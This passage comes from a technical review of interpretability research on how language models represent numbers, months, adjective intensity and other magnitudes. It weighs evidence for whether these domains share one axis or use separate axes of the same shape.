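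| GPT-2 Small, 9.1 | successor head | −35% | −28% | −43% |
| Llama-2-7B, 5.25 | detects items that are in order | −29% | −21% | −13% |
| Llama-2-7B, 20.17 | successor head | −57% | −40% | −27% |

In GPT-2 Small, the successor head seems to play a supporting role. The correct next item usually became the model's top prediction only after the layer 9 neurons had contributed, and removing those neurons reduced performance by more than 90 percent in all three tasks.

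The months circuit in Llama-2-7B also matters for arithmetic. Removing its attention heads caused the model to fail all 50 of the two-digit additions that Lan and colleagues tried, 94 percent of the subtractions, and at least 98 percent of sequences that counted in steps of 1, 2, 3, 10 or 100. Removing randomly chosen components caused it to fail 33 percent of the additions, 20 percent of the subtractions and 3 to 28 percent of the sequences.

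This is a large difference, but random components are a weak baseline. The search selected heads that were important to the model, whereas many randomly chosen components probably do little in any task. A fairer comparison would remove heads that are equally important for something unrelated to numbers. Two tasks can also share a head without sharing a concept. For example, the successor head that Gould and colleagues studied also helps to complete acronyms, but this does not imply that acronyms and months have a common code.

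### One mechanism for sums, months, days and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, because it tests what the shared components compute. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B plain sums and questions such as "what month is six months after August?", along with similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the step was no longer than one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82 percent of the month questions, 92 percent of the weekday questions and 97 percent of the hour questions.

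Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama is asked which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. One would expect it to move six places around a circle instead, since models represent months as a circle. They located the addition at layer 18, on the last token of the prompt, with the method that Steele and colleagues used on mental spaces. Swapping a small subspace just before that layer's neurons act changed the starting month or the step in over 95 percent of cases. The swap for the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often just after the neurons act, which suggests that the model had by then combined the two inputs.

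They then swapped hidden states between tasks in both directions. Putting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question should make the model answer "February", whatever the question was. The model gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. For all three calendar tasks, the success rate was at least 40 percent.

In the other direction, putting the result of "six months after August" into a sum should make the model answer 14. This worked for over 60 percent of the month questions, counting answers of 114, an error the researchers attribute to the calendar tasks never needing a hundreds digit. The swap never made the model name a month, and results that lead to the same month, such as 9 and 21, produced different numbers. When the model had given the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the swap still produced the correct sum,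 here 30, in 63 percent of cases, so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

#### Adding on circles

Llama represents the numbers in these sums as positions on several circles. On a circle with period *T*, the number *n* has the coordinates

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

so its position depends only on the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*. The periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 6 + 8, the period-5 circle combines remainders 1 and 3 to get 4, and the period-10 circle combines 6 and 8 to get 4 again. Fourteen fits both. The short periods help with precision. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that handle odd and even, the model's probabilities spread to neighbouring answers.

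Probes trained only on sums found the same circles in the calendar tasks, even though a year has 12 months and a week has 7 days. Feucht and colleagues also used the probes to change the model's answers. For "four months after March", moving the internal sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and such interventions had the predicted effect in all three calendar tasks. However, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire, where some of them work, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

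Addition at layer 18 depends mostly on 28 of the layer's roughly 14,000 neurons. Switching them off reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 percent. By the same criterion, the researchers identified 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hour neuron were among the 28.

Separate sets of these sizes would take 85 neurons, so sharing saves less than half a percent of the layer. Saving space is therefore unlikely to be the benefit of reuse. Text probably contains many more sums than questions about months, and a model that can turn August into 8 can apply what it learned from sums, so it needs few calendar examples.

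Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes similar reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for adding digits also fire in tasks that aren't posed as sums. According to ht0324's review of the paper, one of these features works like an entry in a lookup table, activating for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promoting outputs ending in 5.

### Adding and judging amounts are different

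The main objection to this evidence is that a rule for "next" or "add" doesn't need a scale of amount. The feature for 6 and 9 responds the same way to 6 + 9 and 36 + 59, although the second sum is more than six times as large. The last-digit features that Gould and colleagues found have the same limitation, since one is active for 2, 32, 172 and "February".

The circles make this precise. On a circle with radius 1, two numbers that differ by *k* are 2|sin(π*k*/*T*)| apart. If all six circles had the same radius, the squared distance between the two numbers would be

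$$\sum_{T} 4\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi k}{T}\right), \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}$$

This is about 10.5 for numbers that differ by 5 and 5.8 for numbers that differ by 10, so 2 is closer to 12 than to 7 in the code. Although the code is good for identifying numbers, it is a poor measure of the difference between them.

Psychologists infer a scale of amount from how quickly people decide which of two numbers is larger. *The Representational Geometry of Number* lists three effects: people are faster when the numbers are further apart, when the numbers are smaller but the gap is the same, and when the ratio between them is greater. Together, these effects imply a line on which larger numbers are packed more closely, whereas a code based on remainders predicts none of the three.

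The real circles may differ in size, and a large circle with a long period would restore the order. On the period-100 circle alone, 2 is 0.31 from 7 and 0.62 from 12. But Feucht and colleagues found that the larger periods were causally unimportant in the calendar tasks, so these tasks rely least on the part of the code that most resembles a scale. They also suspect that their set of 28 neurons omits some with long periods, so the model's full code may resemble a scale more than this set suggests.

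Another problem is that the shared mechanism adds the same 6 for six hours, six days and six months. That suits the task, but a code for duration would have to put six hours well below six months. Feucht and colleagues also did not study questions about distance, such as how many months there are between July and September. Those questions would have been the most informative about a shared code, because their answers are magnitudes.

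The best reply to the objection is that translating into numbers is the hard part, and the model demonstrably does it. A model that converts August to 8 to add could also convert dates and lengths to numbers to compare them. Probes on the names would then miss the shared code. In Llama, the circle of months is found on the month's token, while the number code appears at layer 18 on the last token, where the circle isn't yet detectable. Experimenters looking for transfer between space and time should therefore also probe the point where the model has to answer.

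It is less clear whether models make this translation for magnitudes. Cacioli found that two models represented durations and lengths with logarithmic geometry but performed at chance when asked to compare them. His items mixed units, and the models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" differently, so they may have failed at converting units rather than at comparing amounts.

### An intensity vector for adjectives

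Research on adjectives avoids this objection because intensity is a matter of degree. In *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020) subtracted BERT's hidden state for a mild adjective, such as "pretty", from its hidden state for an extreme adjective on the same scale, such as "gorgeous". The subtraction should remove the shared meaning, here beauty, and leave the difference in intensity. They averaged these differences over ten sentences per scale and over all the scales in a dataset to get a single intensity vector. They then ranked other adjectives by the cosine between each one's hidden state and this vector.

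This tests transfer between properties, because the vector is built from some scales and tested on others. The researchers used three datasets of adjective scales ordered by people, such as damp, moist, wet. When they built a vector from one dataset to test on another, they left out every scale whose mildest or most extreme adjective also appeared in the test set. The table shows how often the vector gave the correct relation between two adjectives, using the best layer in each case. It also includes results for the same method with word2vec embeddings and for a ranking that treats rarer words as more intense.

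| Test set | Source of the vector | BERT | word2vec | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd (330 pairs) | DeMelo | 0.739 | 0.657 | 0.606 |
| Wilkinson (61 pairs) | DeMelo | 0.918 | 0.787 | 0.754 |
| DeMelo (548 pairs) | Crowd | 0.646 | 0.633 | 0.575 |

The scores on DeMelo are lower partly because 44 percent of its scales contain ties, which a continuous score rarely reproduces. One pair of words was enough to produce a usable vector. "Awesome" minus "good" scored 0.653 on DeMelo and 0.709 on Crowd. "Horrible" minus "bad" scored lower, at 0.611 and 0.648.

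The vector seems to capture roughly how far a word is from neutral in either direction, which is closer to distance than to amount. Each scale runs from mild to extreme on one side of neutral, so "silent" ranks above "quiet" although it means less sound. The vector from "awesome" and "good" also worked on DeMelo, where about half of the adjectives with a known polarity are negative.

Word frequency is an obvious confound, because the mildest adjective was more common than the most extreme one in 75 percent of the scales. Subtracting mild from extreme therefore also gives a direction from common to rare. The vector did better than frequency alone, so it contains something more, but part of its success could still come from frequency. The same confound would matter a great deal in a transfer test on places, because distant places also tend to be mentioned less.

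Garí Soler and Apidianaki didn't apply their vector to numbers, dates or places. The closest comparison comes from Singh, who found low cosine similarities between size adjectives, digits and months. This result is consistent with either shared or separate axes.

### One code for numerals

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, studied how consistent the code for numerals is across contexts, layers and models. They designed a probe that assumes waves like those in the addition circles. For a hidden state *x*, it gives every whole number *r* from 0 to 999 a score,

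$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_{j} a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j r)\,(Wx)_j$$

and picks the number with the highest. Training sets the linear map *W* and the size *a*, shift φ and frequency *f* of each wave. Because the waves continue smoothly from one number to the next, the probe can identify numbers that were not in its training data.

They tested three kinds of consistency:

- **Contexts.** The training text came from arithmetic, medicine, cooking and descriptions of time. On held-out numbers in six models, the probe was usually more than 90 percent accurate, with most of the poor results in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did much worse on ordinary text.
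- **Layers.** Probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100 percent accurate on the missing layer in all six models, unless it was near the beginning or end.
- **Models.** In eight models from three families, the patterns of distances among numerals were more alike than those among random word pieces. Every pair of models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies.

"Universal" therefore has two meanings. Within a model, the same directions encode a number in different contexts and layers, so the code is shared in the strict sense. Between models, the researchers compared patterns and frequencies but did not apply one model's probe to another, so their results show only that the codes have the same shape.

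Days and months also fit the wave pattern. A probe trained on all the items but one identified the held-out item for 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months in every model, failing only on the first item in each sequence. But Štefánik and colleagues fitted a new probe for each kind of sequence, so this result is equally compatible with one shared axis and with separate axes of the same shape. The transfer of Gould and colleagues' numeral probe is better evidence of sharing, although it comes from an older model and covers only the last digit.

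The probe also identifies which number a numeral stands for, which isn't the same as how large it is. It would return 500 for both 500 milligrams and 500 kilometres. A probe for size is more relevant, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* trained one to predict the logarithm of a number from Mistral-7B's hidden states. A single linear probe worked for both ordinary decimals and scientific notation, so the direction it found doesn't depend on one notation. Its R-squared was 0.51 in real scientific papers, where numbers play many roles, well below the near-perfect score on artificial prompts.

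This probe and the intensity vector are the two findings here that involve degree, so the objection about adding doesn't apply to them. But each covers only one domain, written numbers for the probe and adjectives for the intensity vector. Research on numeric facts about people and places comes closer to testing across domains. It includes the search by Takagi and colleagues for subspaces shared by different attributes, and experiments on whether editing one attribute changes another.

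## The view that each domain has its own axis of the same shape

On this view, a language model learns separate scales for lengths, durations and sizes. The scales can resemble one another without sharing any directions, because similar text and similar training pressures shaped them. For example, Karkada and colleagues use a symmetry argument to derive the circle of months and the curve of years from word counts alone. Two other pressures act on almost any ordered domain: training penalises large weights, and text mentions small amounts far more often than large ones.

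Few studies have measured both shape and directions on the same items, and only some of those compare different kinds of quantity.

### How weight decay lines up ordered items

Singh used a task from animal psychology in which subjects learn that A comes before B and B before C, then have to infer that A comes before C. People and many animals can do this, and they judge distant pairs faster and more accurately than neighbouring ones, which suggests that they read positions off a mental line rather than chaining the facts together. Singh trained tiny one-layer models only on neighbouring pairs from a hidden ordering of 10, 15 or 20 made-up items, then tested them on all the other pairs.

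As the models learned to order the distant pairs, the items' vectors lined up. With 15 items, position along the first principal component correlated with rank at 0.96. The models were also more confident about pairs that were further apart, even once they got every answer right. With further training, the vectors became less aligned and accuracy on distant pairs fell, so Singh reports results from the point in training where that accuracy peaked.

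He explains the line by weight decay, the part of training that shrinks weights towards zero. Let **h**ᵢ be the vector of item *i*, and suppose the model compares items by a score *s*ᵢ = **w**·**h**ᵢ along a fixed direction **w** of length 1. To get every training pair right by a margin γ, it needs *s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ ≥ γ for each pair of neighbours. Weight decay favours the shortest vectors that meet this condition. Each vector has a part along **w** and a part perpendicular to it, so its squared length is

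$$\|\mathbf{h}_i\|^2 = s_i^2 + \|\mathbf{h}_i^{\perp}\|^2$$

The perpendicular part adds length without affecting any comparison, so in the best solution it is zero and all the items lie on a line along **w**. That leaves the sum of the squared scores to minimise, which is smallest when neighbouring scores are exactly γ apart and the scores are centred on zero. For five items and a margin of 1, the scores are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

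In the trained models, the items at the two ends sat further out than they would if all the items were evenly spaced. Singh attributes this to each end item appearing in only one training comparison, while the others appear in two. But the same is true in the problem he solved, and its solution is evenly spaced. A likelier cause is the loss he trained on, which has no fixed margin and keeps falling as the gaps widen. Weight decay then keeps the middle gaps smaller, because widening one of them pushes half of the items further from zero, while widening an end gap can move just one item.

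The argument applies to one ordering and one direction **w**. Two orderings would end up on the same line if the model used the same **w** for both, and on two lines if it used two directions. Weight decay can therefore explain why ordered domains have a similar shape, but it doesn't predict whether they share an axis, as Singh points out.

### Digits, months and sizes

Singh's evidence for separate axes is that his probe directions for digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B have low cosine similarity (below 0.2). With so few items, a completely shared axis could also produce cosines this low.

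There are other reasons for caution. The digit probe's R-squared on left-out digits fell below zero in some middle layers, partly because the digit 0 sat far from the other nine. At those layers the probe's direction didn't track digits, so its angle with the other directions is meaningless. The months are also a poor test because they form a cycle. Their rank correlated at only 0.41 with position along a principal component, compared with 0.81 for digits. Singh also gave the model each word on its own, so nothing in the input indicated that "5" was an amount or "May" a month.

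His results support a weak version of the claim about shape, because the items in each domain were at least partly in order along some direction.

### Logarithmic scales for numbers, durations and lengths

Cacioli provides the most direct evidence that models' representations of different magnitudes have the same shape. His RSA results favoured a logarithmic scale for numbers, durations and lengths. In his two main models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the correlation with that scale ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. (The paper gives 0.68 both as the lowest correlation and as the lowest R-squared of a curve fit, so one of the two labels may be wrong.) He found the same pattern for numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the correlations were lower, at most 0.79 in every layer except the last.

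Two controls make it unlikely that the pattern for numbers is a side effect of how they are written or how common they are. The logarithm of the number accounted for 55 to 63 percent of the variance in the distances between hidden states, while digit count accounted for 8 to 15 percent. A set of 26 nouns, chosen to be about as probable as the 26 numbers, did not show the pattern.

But the choice of test items limits what the fit can establish. The 26 numbers run from 1 to 10 in ones, then mostly in tens to 100, then in larger steps to 1,000. A number's position in this list correlates at 0.99 with its logarithm, so a model that spaced common round numbers evenly would look logarithmic. The durations and lengths have a similar problem because they mix units. Seconds, minutes, hours and days are spaced roughly logarithmically, so a model that grouped durations by unit and ordered the units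 could produce much of the pattern without representing how long anything lasts.

Since RSA ignores directions, a single shared axis would produce these results as easily as separate axes would.

### Efficient coding

Why would a model space amounts logarithmically? Cacioli's answer comes from research on the senses, where the theory of efficient coding holds that a system with limited capacity should devote it to the values it meets most often. Suppose a system can distinguish only a fixed number of levels. It conveys the most information when it uses all the levels equally often, so the levels have to be narrow where values are common and wide where they are rare. The number of levels between two amounts *a* and *b* is then proportional to how often amounts in that range occur:

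$$\text{levels between } a \text{ and } b \;\propto\; \int_a^b p(s)\,ds$$

If an amount's frequency *p*(*s*) is proportional to 1/*s*, the integral is log(*b*/*a*). The range from 1 to 10 then gets as many levels as the range from 10 to 100, so the scale is logarithmic. This scale also produces Weber's law, the finding that the smallest difference people can notice is a fixed percentage of the amount.

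Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 in 500,000 web pages to see whether text has this property. Their frequency fell as 1/*s*^0.77, somewhat more slowly than 1/*s*. He considers this close enough because the theory gives roughly logarithmic compression for any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5.

The models compress numbers more than the word counts predict. In the simple version of the theory above, an exponent of 0.77 makes the scale proportional to *s*^0.23. The step from 100 to 1,000 would then be nearly three times as long as the step from 1 to 10, whereas on a logarithmic scale the two are equal. When Cacioli fitted a power of this kind to the models' representations of numbers, the exponent was about 0.01, which is almost purely logarithmic. He suggests that the models may compress numbers more strongly because they have to fit them into a space crowded with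 other information. However, the exponent was the same in all three models, which could mean that the fitting procedure had reached its lower limit.

Efficient coding fits well with separate axes, because each domain could acquire a compressed scale from its own word frequencies without any link to the others. However, Cacioli counted only whole numbers, so we can only assume that mentions of durations and lengths also become rarer as the values grow. He also didn't train a model on text with different frequencies to test whether frequency causes the compression.

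### Comparing amounts

An axis of the right shape did not make the models good at comparing magnitudes. Cacioli asked them in several formats which of two amounts was larger.

| What the model compared | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight" | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Numbers in a short piece of context | 90.6% | 86.3% |
| Plain numerals | 99.9% | 50.0% |
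| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% |
| Lengths | 49.7% | 50.0% |

When Llama compared numbers in different formats, its accuracy rose from 75 percent when the larger amount exceeded the smaller by 5 percent to 89 percent when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated from this that Llama needs a difference of about 20 percent to tell two amounts apart. That is within the human range of 10 to 25 percent, but the estimate's confidence interval runs from 4 to 36 percent. Mistral's accuracy depended more on the absolute difference between the amounts than on their ratio.

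Mistral scored 50 percent on plain numerals, giving the same letter every time. Cacioli interprets this as a failure to compare numbers at all, but the wording of the question is probably the cause, since both models were more than 97 percent accurate in his intervention experiment, which also used plain numerals.

The chance-level results for durations and lengths may only reflect the mixed units in the questions. Cacioli found that hidden states were less similar for the same amount in two different units than for two different amounts in the same unit.

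In his preregistration, a public plan filed before he collected data, Cacioli said he would switch to seconds for all durations and metres for all lengths if the same amount looked too different across units. The check met this condition, but he skipped the single-unit version because both models had performed at chance anyway. They had done so on the mixed-unit questions, which the single-unit version was meant to replace, so it remains unknown whether the two models can compare 300 seconds with 900 seconds.

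### Where the scale affects the answer

Cacioli tested whether the models use their scale for numbers by fitting a probe for the logarithm of the number and pushing hidden states along the probe's direction while the models compared numbers in different formats. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as random directions did, and stronger pushes had larger effects. At layer 23, where the logarithmic shape was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions.

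The paper reports the effect at layer 23 as 0.1 percentage points in a results table but as 1.1 in the discussion, compared with 0.9 for random directions. The 1.1 figure is probably correct, because its ratio to 0.9 matches the reported ratio of 1.2. Either way, the early layer has the larger effect.

The contrast between early and late layers is less clear in Mistral, where the push had 2.9 times the effect of random directions at layer 13 and 2.3 times at layer 22. The direction itself is also uncertain because the probe overfitted. Countless other directions would have fitted the 26 numbers just as well, and Cacioli tried only one. He did confirm that the main axis of variation among the numbers correlates with their logarithm above 0.80, but the late layers could still use magnitude along some other direction, or in a way that no single direction captures.

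If the late layers don't use the logarithmic scale, its usefulness for comparison can't explain its shape. That would fit the idea that the shape comes largely from the text. It would also mean that two domains could have matching scales in those layers without the match serving any purpose.

### The same numbers in different tasks

Separate directions can occur within a single domain. *The Representational Geometry of Number* looked at the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantities, comparisons, arithmetic, order, odd and even numbers, and primes. It used BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics.

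The paper first compared shapes using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to match another as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, but it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when the researchers shuffled the number labels. The numbers therefore kept nearly the same arrangement from task to task.

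To test whether tasks share directions, the researchers measured how much of one task's variance the main axes of variation for another task captured. In the mathematical Qwen, this overlap was usually below 0.2. It was highest, at 0.36 to 0.42, between sentences about the next number and sentences about the previous one. The paper concludes that the model uses different subspaces for different tasks and relates them by linear maps.

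Low overlap is weaker evidence for separate axes than it seems, because the overlap measure includes all the variance in the hidden states. Much of that variance could come from differences between sentences and little from the number, so overlap could be low even if the number lay along the same direction in every task. Štefánik and colleagues found that a probe trained on ordinary text could identify numbers in arithmetic prompts, which suggests that at least some directions are shared.

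This study covers only one domain, which makes it useful for interpreting comparisons between domains. If changing the task can lower the overlap for a single set of numbers, then low overlap between lengths and durations might come from the sentences they appear in. Researchers should therefore also measure the overlap for one domain across two kinds of sentence, and treat the result as the most overlap to expect between two domains.

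### Water and Celsius

*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of directions and shape. They asked whether a model arranges words for water, such as "ice", "puddle" and "steam", in the same way as temperatures in degrees Celsius. They gave each of 18 water words a rough temperature, from −10 °C for ice to 105 °C for steam. They computed a vector for each word and each temperature by averaging the hidden states of texts that mention it and subtracting the average for texts that don't. No text contained both a water word and a numerical temperature.

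They then compared moves, their term for differences between two vectors in the same domain. The move from icy water to boiling water, for example, corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. They measured the cosine between every pair of moves within each domain, then correlated the two sets of cosines. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the correlation at layer 10 was 0.62. When they shuffled the temperatures among the water words, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 in only 5 percent of shuffles. The average isn't zero because two moves that start or end at the same word are always somewhat alike. The result held for Fahrenheit and in two models with 32 billion parameters.

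The directions hardly matched, with an average cosine of 0.07 between a water move and the corresponding Celsius move. Cowley and colleagues therefore conclude that the two domains are arranged similarly but share no direction for "warmer".

However, the moves are far from parallel even within a domain, and this limits how high the cosine between domains could be. Suppose that each water move has a component *a* along a common "warmer" direction, each Celsius move has a component *b* along the same direction, and the moves are otherwise unrelated. The average cosine would be *a*² among water moves, *b*² among Celsius moves and *ab* between the two. Cowley and colleagues report 0.16 among water moves and 0.24 among Celsius moves, so complete sharing would give

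$$ab = \sqrt{0.16 \times 0.24} \approx 0.20$$

The observed 0.07 is about a third of this. It counts against a completely shared axis but leaves room for a partly shared one.

The same method found a clearer common direction for size and importance, which are both matters of degree. Cowley and colleagues paired "tiny" with "negligible", "large" with "significant", and so on. At layer 10, corresponding moves along the two scales had an average cosine of 0.23, while shuffled pairs exceeded 0.12 only 5 percent of the time. The arrangement of the two scales also matched better than chance, so they partly shared both shape and direction. This may be because English speakers often call an important matter "big", although the texts used to produce the vectors used the size words only literally.

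Some of the vectors may be poor. The researchers added a Celsius vector to the model's hidden states to make it write about that temperature, but this mostly failed, with an average score of at most 0.5 out of 2. The water vectors worked much better. Poor vectors would add noise to the comparison and lower the cosines, which would again make the directions look more separate than they are.

### Hierarchies, brackets and tables

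In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies, such as Cairo within Egypt within Northern Africa. This is one of the few studies to test decoding, intervention and shape across the same domains (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics), although hierarchies aren't magnitudes. For each domain and level, the researchers estimated a linear map from an item's hidden state to that of its parent. Running the map backwards gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Egypt".

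In Llama-3.1-8B, a map from one domain often assigned items to parents in another domain fairly accurately, but interventions transferred much less well. Within a domain, subtracting the direction for the current parent and adding the one for a different parent made the model prefer the new parent in 35 to 67 percent of cases. With a map from another domain, the success rate fell sharply, to nearly zero for some pairs of domains. The subspaces that the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within them.

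Decoding can transfer between domains without a shared axis. Even when the researchers used a map from another domain, they computed the directions from the hidden states of the target domain's own parents, so a map that did little more than match words with related meanings might transfer well. The failure of most interventions is more informative, and it suggests that what the model uses to name a parent differs between domains.

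Sakata and colleagues compared shapes using a method that grows a ball around every point and records the sizes at which the balls merge into clusters or close into loops. The method doesn't require pairing items across domains, which is useful because animals, for example, have no counterparts among cities. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of ordinary nouns. But the researchers had passed the vectors in all five domains through a fitted map and scaled them to the same length, and they had not done this to the nouns' hidden states, so some of the similarity between the domains may come from this processing.

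The shape of the axis can differ between domains. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examined four kinds of ordered position or quantity in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B: how deeply a bracket is nested, how far a line of code is indented, where a cell lies in a table, and a number's order of magnitude. In all three models, one principal component captured over 90 percent of the variance among the average hidden states for bracket depths, and likewise for table columns. Indentation took two or three components, and orders of magnitude took four or five. The averages for orders of magnitude also showed no clear progression from small to large, although linear probes could partly recover the magnitude.

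That last result seems to contradict Cacioli's logarithmic scale, probably because the two studies used different text. Cacioli put every number into the same five sentences, whereas this study took numbers from web pages, where a four-digit number is often a year and a two-digit one may be an age or a price. So the average hidden state for an order of magnitude reflects how such numbers are typically used as well as their size. It is also possible that a clean scale appears only when a sentence gives the model little else to represent.

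In Gemma-2-2B at layer 8, bracket depth 0 had its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so much of the apparent line may be the contrast between zero and everything else. Most of the features that several tasks shared also responded to the value 0 or to the beginning of a structure. Together with the outlying 0 in Singh's results, this suggests leaving zero out of transfer tests, because a probe that detects only the start of a scale would otherwise look like evidence of a common code for order.

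The table below compares the findings on directions and shape.

| What the study compared | Did directions carry over? | Did shape carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, months and size adjectives | Unclear (low cosines from few items) | Partly |
| Numbers, durations and lengths | Not tested | Yes, but units may explain some of it |
| The numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks | Little overlap, which could reflect the sentences | Yes |
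| Water words and degrees Celsius | Weakly at most | Yes |
| Size and importance | Weakly | Yes |
| Five hierarchies | For decoding, but mostly not for interventions | Probably |
| Brackets, indentation, tables and orders of magnitude | Mainly for the value 0 | For some pairs only |

Shape carries over more reliably than directions do, as the view predicts. But apart from Singh's, only two rows compare magnitudes from different domains. One is for lengths and durations, where nobody tested directions, and the other is for size and importance, where directions were partly shared.

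### Relating two domains through a linear map

Separate axes would be a handicap if a model could never bring the values on them together. A linear map solves this. Suppose that the hidden state for a length of *s* is *s***u** and the hidden state for a duration of *t* is *t***v**, with **u** and **v** at right angles. The matrix

$$M = \mathbf{v}\mathbf{u}^\top \quad\text{gives}\quad M(s\mathbf{u}) = s\,\mathbf{v}$$

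because **u**ᵀ**u** = 1. It moves the length onto the axis for durations and keeps its value. If a domain needs several directions, the map has to rotate one subspace onto the other, and this works for every item only if the two have the same shape. With different shapes, a linear map would put some items in the wrong place, and the model would need a more complicated calculation.

Attention heads are a natural place for such maps. A head decides how much one token should draw on another by multiplying each hidden state by a matrix and taking the dot product of the results. With **h**₁ and **h**₂ as the two hidden states and *Q* and *K* as the matrices, the score is

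$$(Q\mathbf{h}_1)\cdot(K\mathbf{h}_2) = \mathbf{h}_1^\top Q^\top K\,\mathbf{h}_2$$

If a model represents length along a unit vector **u** and duration along a unit vector **v**, and *Q*ᵀ*K* contains the term **uv**ᵀ, then a length *s* and a duration *t* contribute *st* to the attention score, as if they lay on one axis. If the values lie on a circle or a curve, the same operation can give the highest score when two positions match, so the score can be used to compare them.

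Models work this way in at least one case. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations* describes a finding by Gurnee and others that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line as a position on a curve. Attention heads twist and align this curve to calculate the distance to the end of the line. Cowley and colleagues cite the same work as an example of heads aligning two distant sets of representations before comparing them. They suspect that models keep related domains in similar arrangements because comparing them then takes little computation. They have no causal evidence for this, and the similarity could equally be a by-product of the text.

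A linear map between two domains is easy to find by chance. The representations of nine numbers, once centered on their average, span at most eight dimensions. If they span all eight, some linear map will send them exactly to any other nine centered points. *The Representational Geometry of Number* supports its claim about linear maps with canonical correlations, typically 0.80 to 0.90, which measure how well the items' values agree along the best-matched pair of directions, one from each task. But these correlations can be high by chance when there are many dimensions and few items, and the paper gives no shuffled baseline for them. Its Procrustes result is better evidence because it has a baseline and allows only rotation, shifting and rescaling.

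A more convincing test would fit the map on some of the items and check whether it maps the rest correctly. Even if it did, the researcher would have fitted the map, and the model might not use one. To show that it does, an experimenter could add the spatial direction **u** to a hidden state while the model judges which of two events lasted longer, then do the same with *M***u**. If the axes are separate, only *M***u** should change the answer. The experimenter would also have to find the attention heads that apply the map and show that removing them impairs comparisons between the two domains but not within either one.

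If such heads exist, a probe on the names of lengths and durations would find two axes, while a probe on the heads' output might find one.

Logarithmic scales would make these maps especially simple. The time a journey takes is its length divided by the speed, so

$$\log(\text{time}) = \log(\text{length}) - \log(\text{speed})$$

and at a fixed speed the model would only have to move a value from one axis to the other and subtract a constant. Converting minutes to seconds is easier still, since it adds log 60 and requires no change of axis, but Cacioli's check on units gave no sign of even this simpler conversion.

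## The view that models compare quantities by surface form and units

On this view, a model's apparent sense of amount is a collection of rules tied to digits, number words and units. A model can tell that 3 kilometres is longer than 2 metres because 3 is more than 2 and kilometres are longer than metres, without putting the two lengths on a common scale. If models mostly work like this, there may be no shared representation of magnitude to transfer between domains.

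### Comparing lengths and masses

In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. They tested five base models (Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion) and two Qwen3 models trained to follow instructions. The numerals ranged from 0.001 to just under 10,000. The units were metric or imperial lengths, metric masses, or a mixture of metric and imperial.

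Write the first quantity as a numeral *r*₁ with a unit of size *s*₁, and the second as *r*₂ with *s*₂. The correct answer depends on the sign of a margin, here with logarithms to base 10:

$$m = (\log r_1 - \log r_2) + (\log s_1 - \log s_2)$$

The first bracket is the number difference and the second is the unit difference. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, these differences are 1.96 and −2, so the margin is −0.04 and 1.2 m is slightly larger.

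In every model, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. A model with a noisy sense of amount would also struggle with close comparisons, so this pattern alone doesn't favour the view. The researchers therefore tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer, measured as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token. They fitted linear regressions with various inputs on 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 more. The table gives R-squared for metric lengths in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. Close comparisons are those with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2.

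| Inputs to the regression | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of the two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Whether each difference exceeds various thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |

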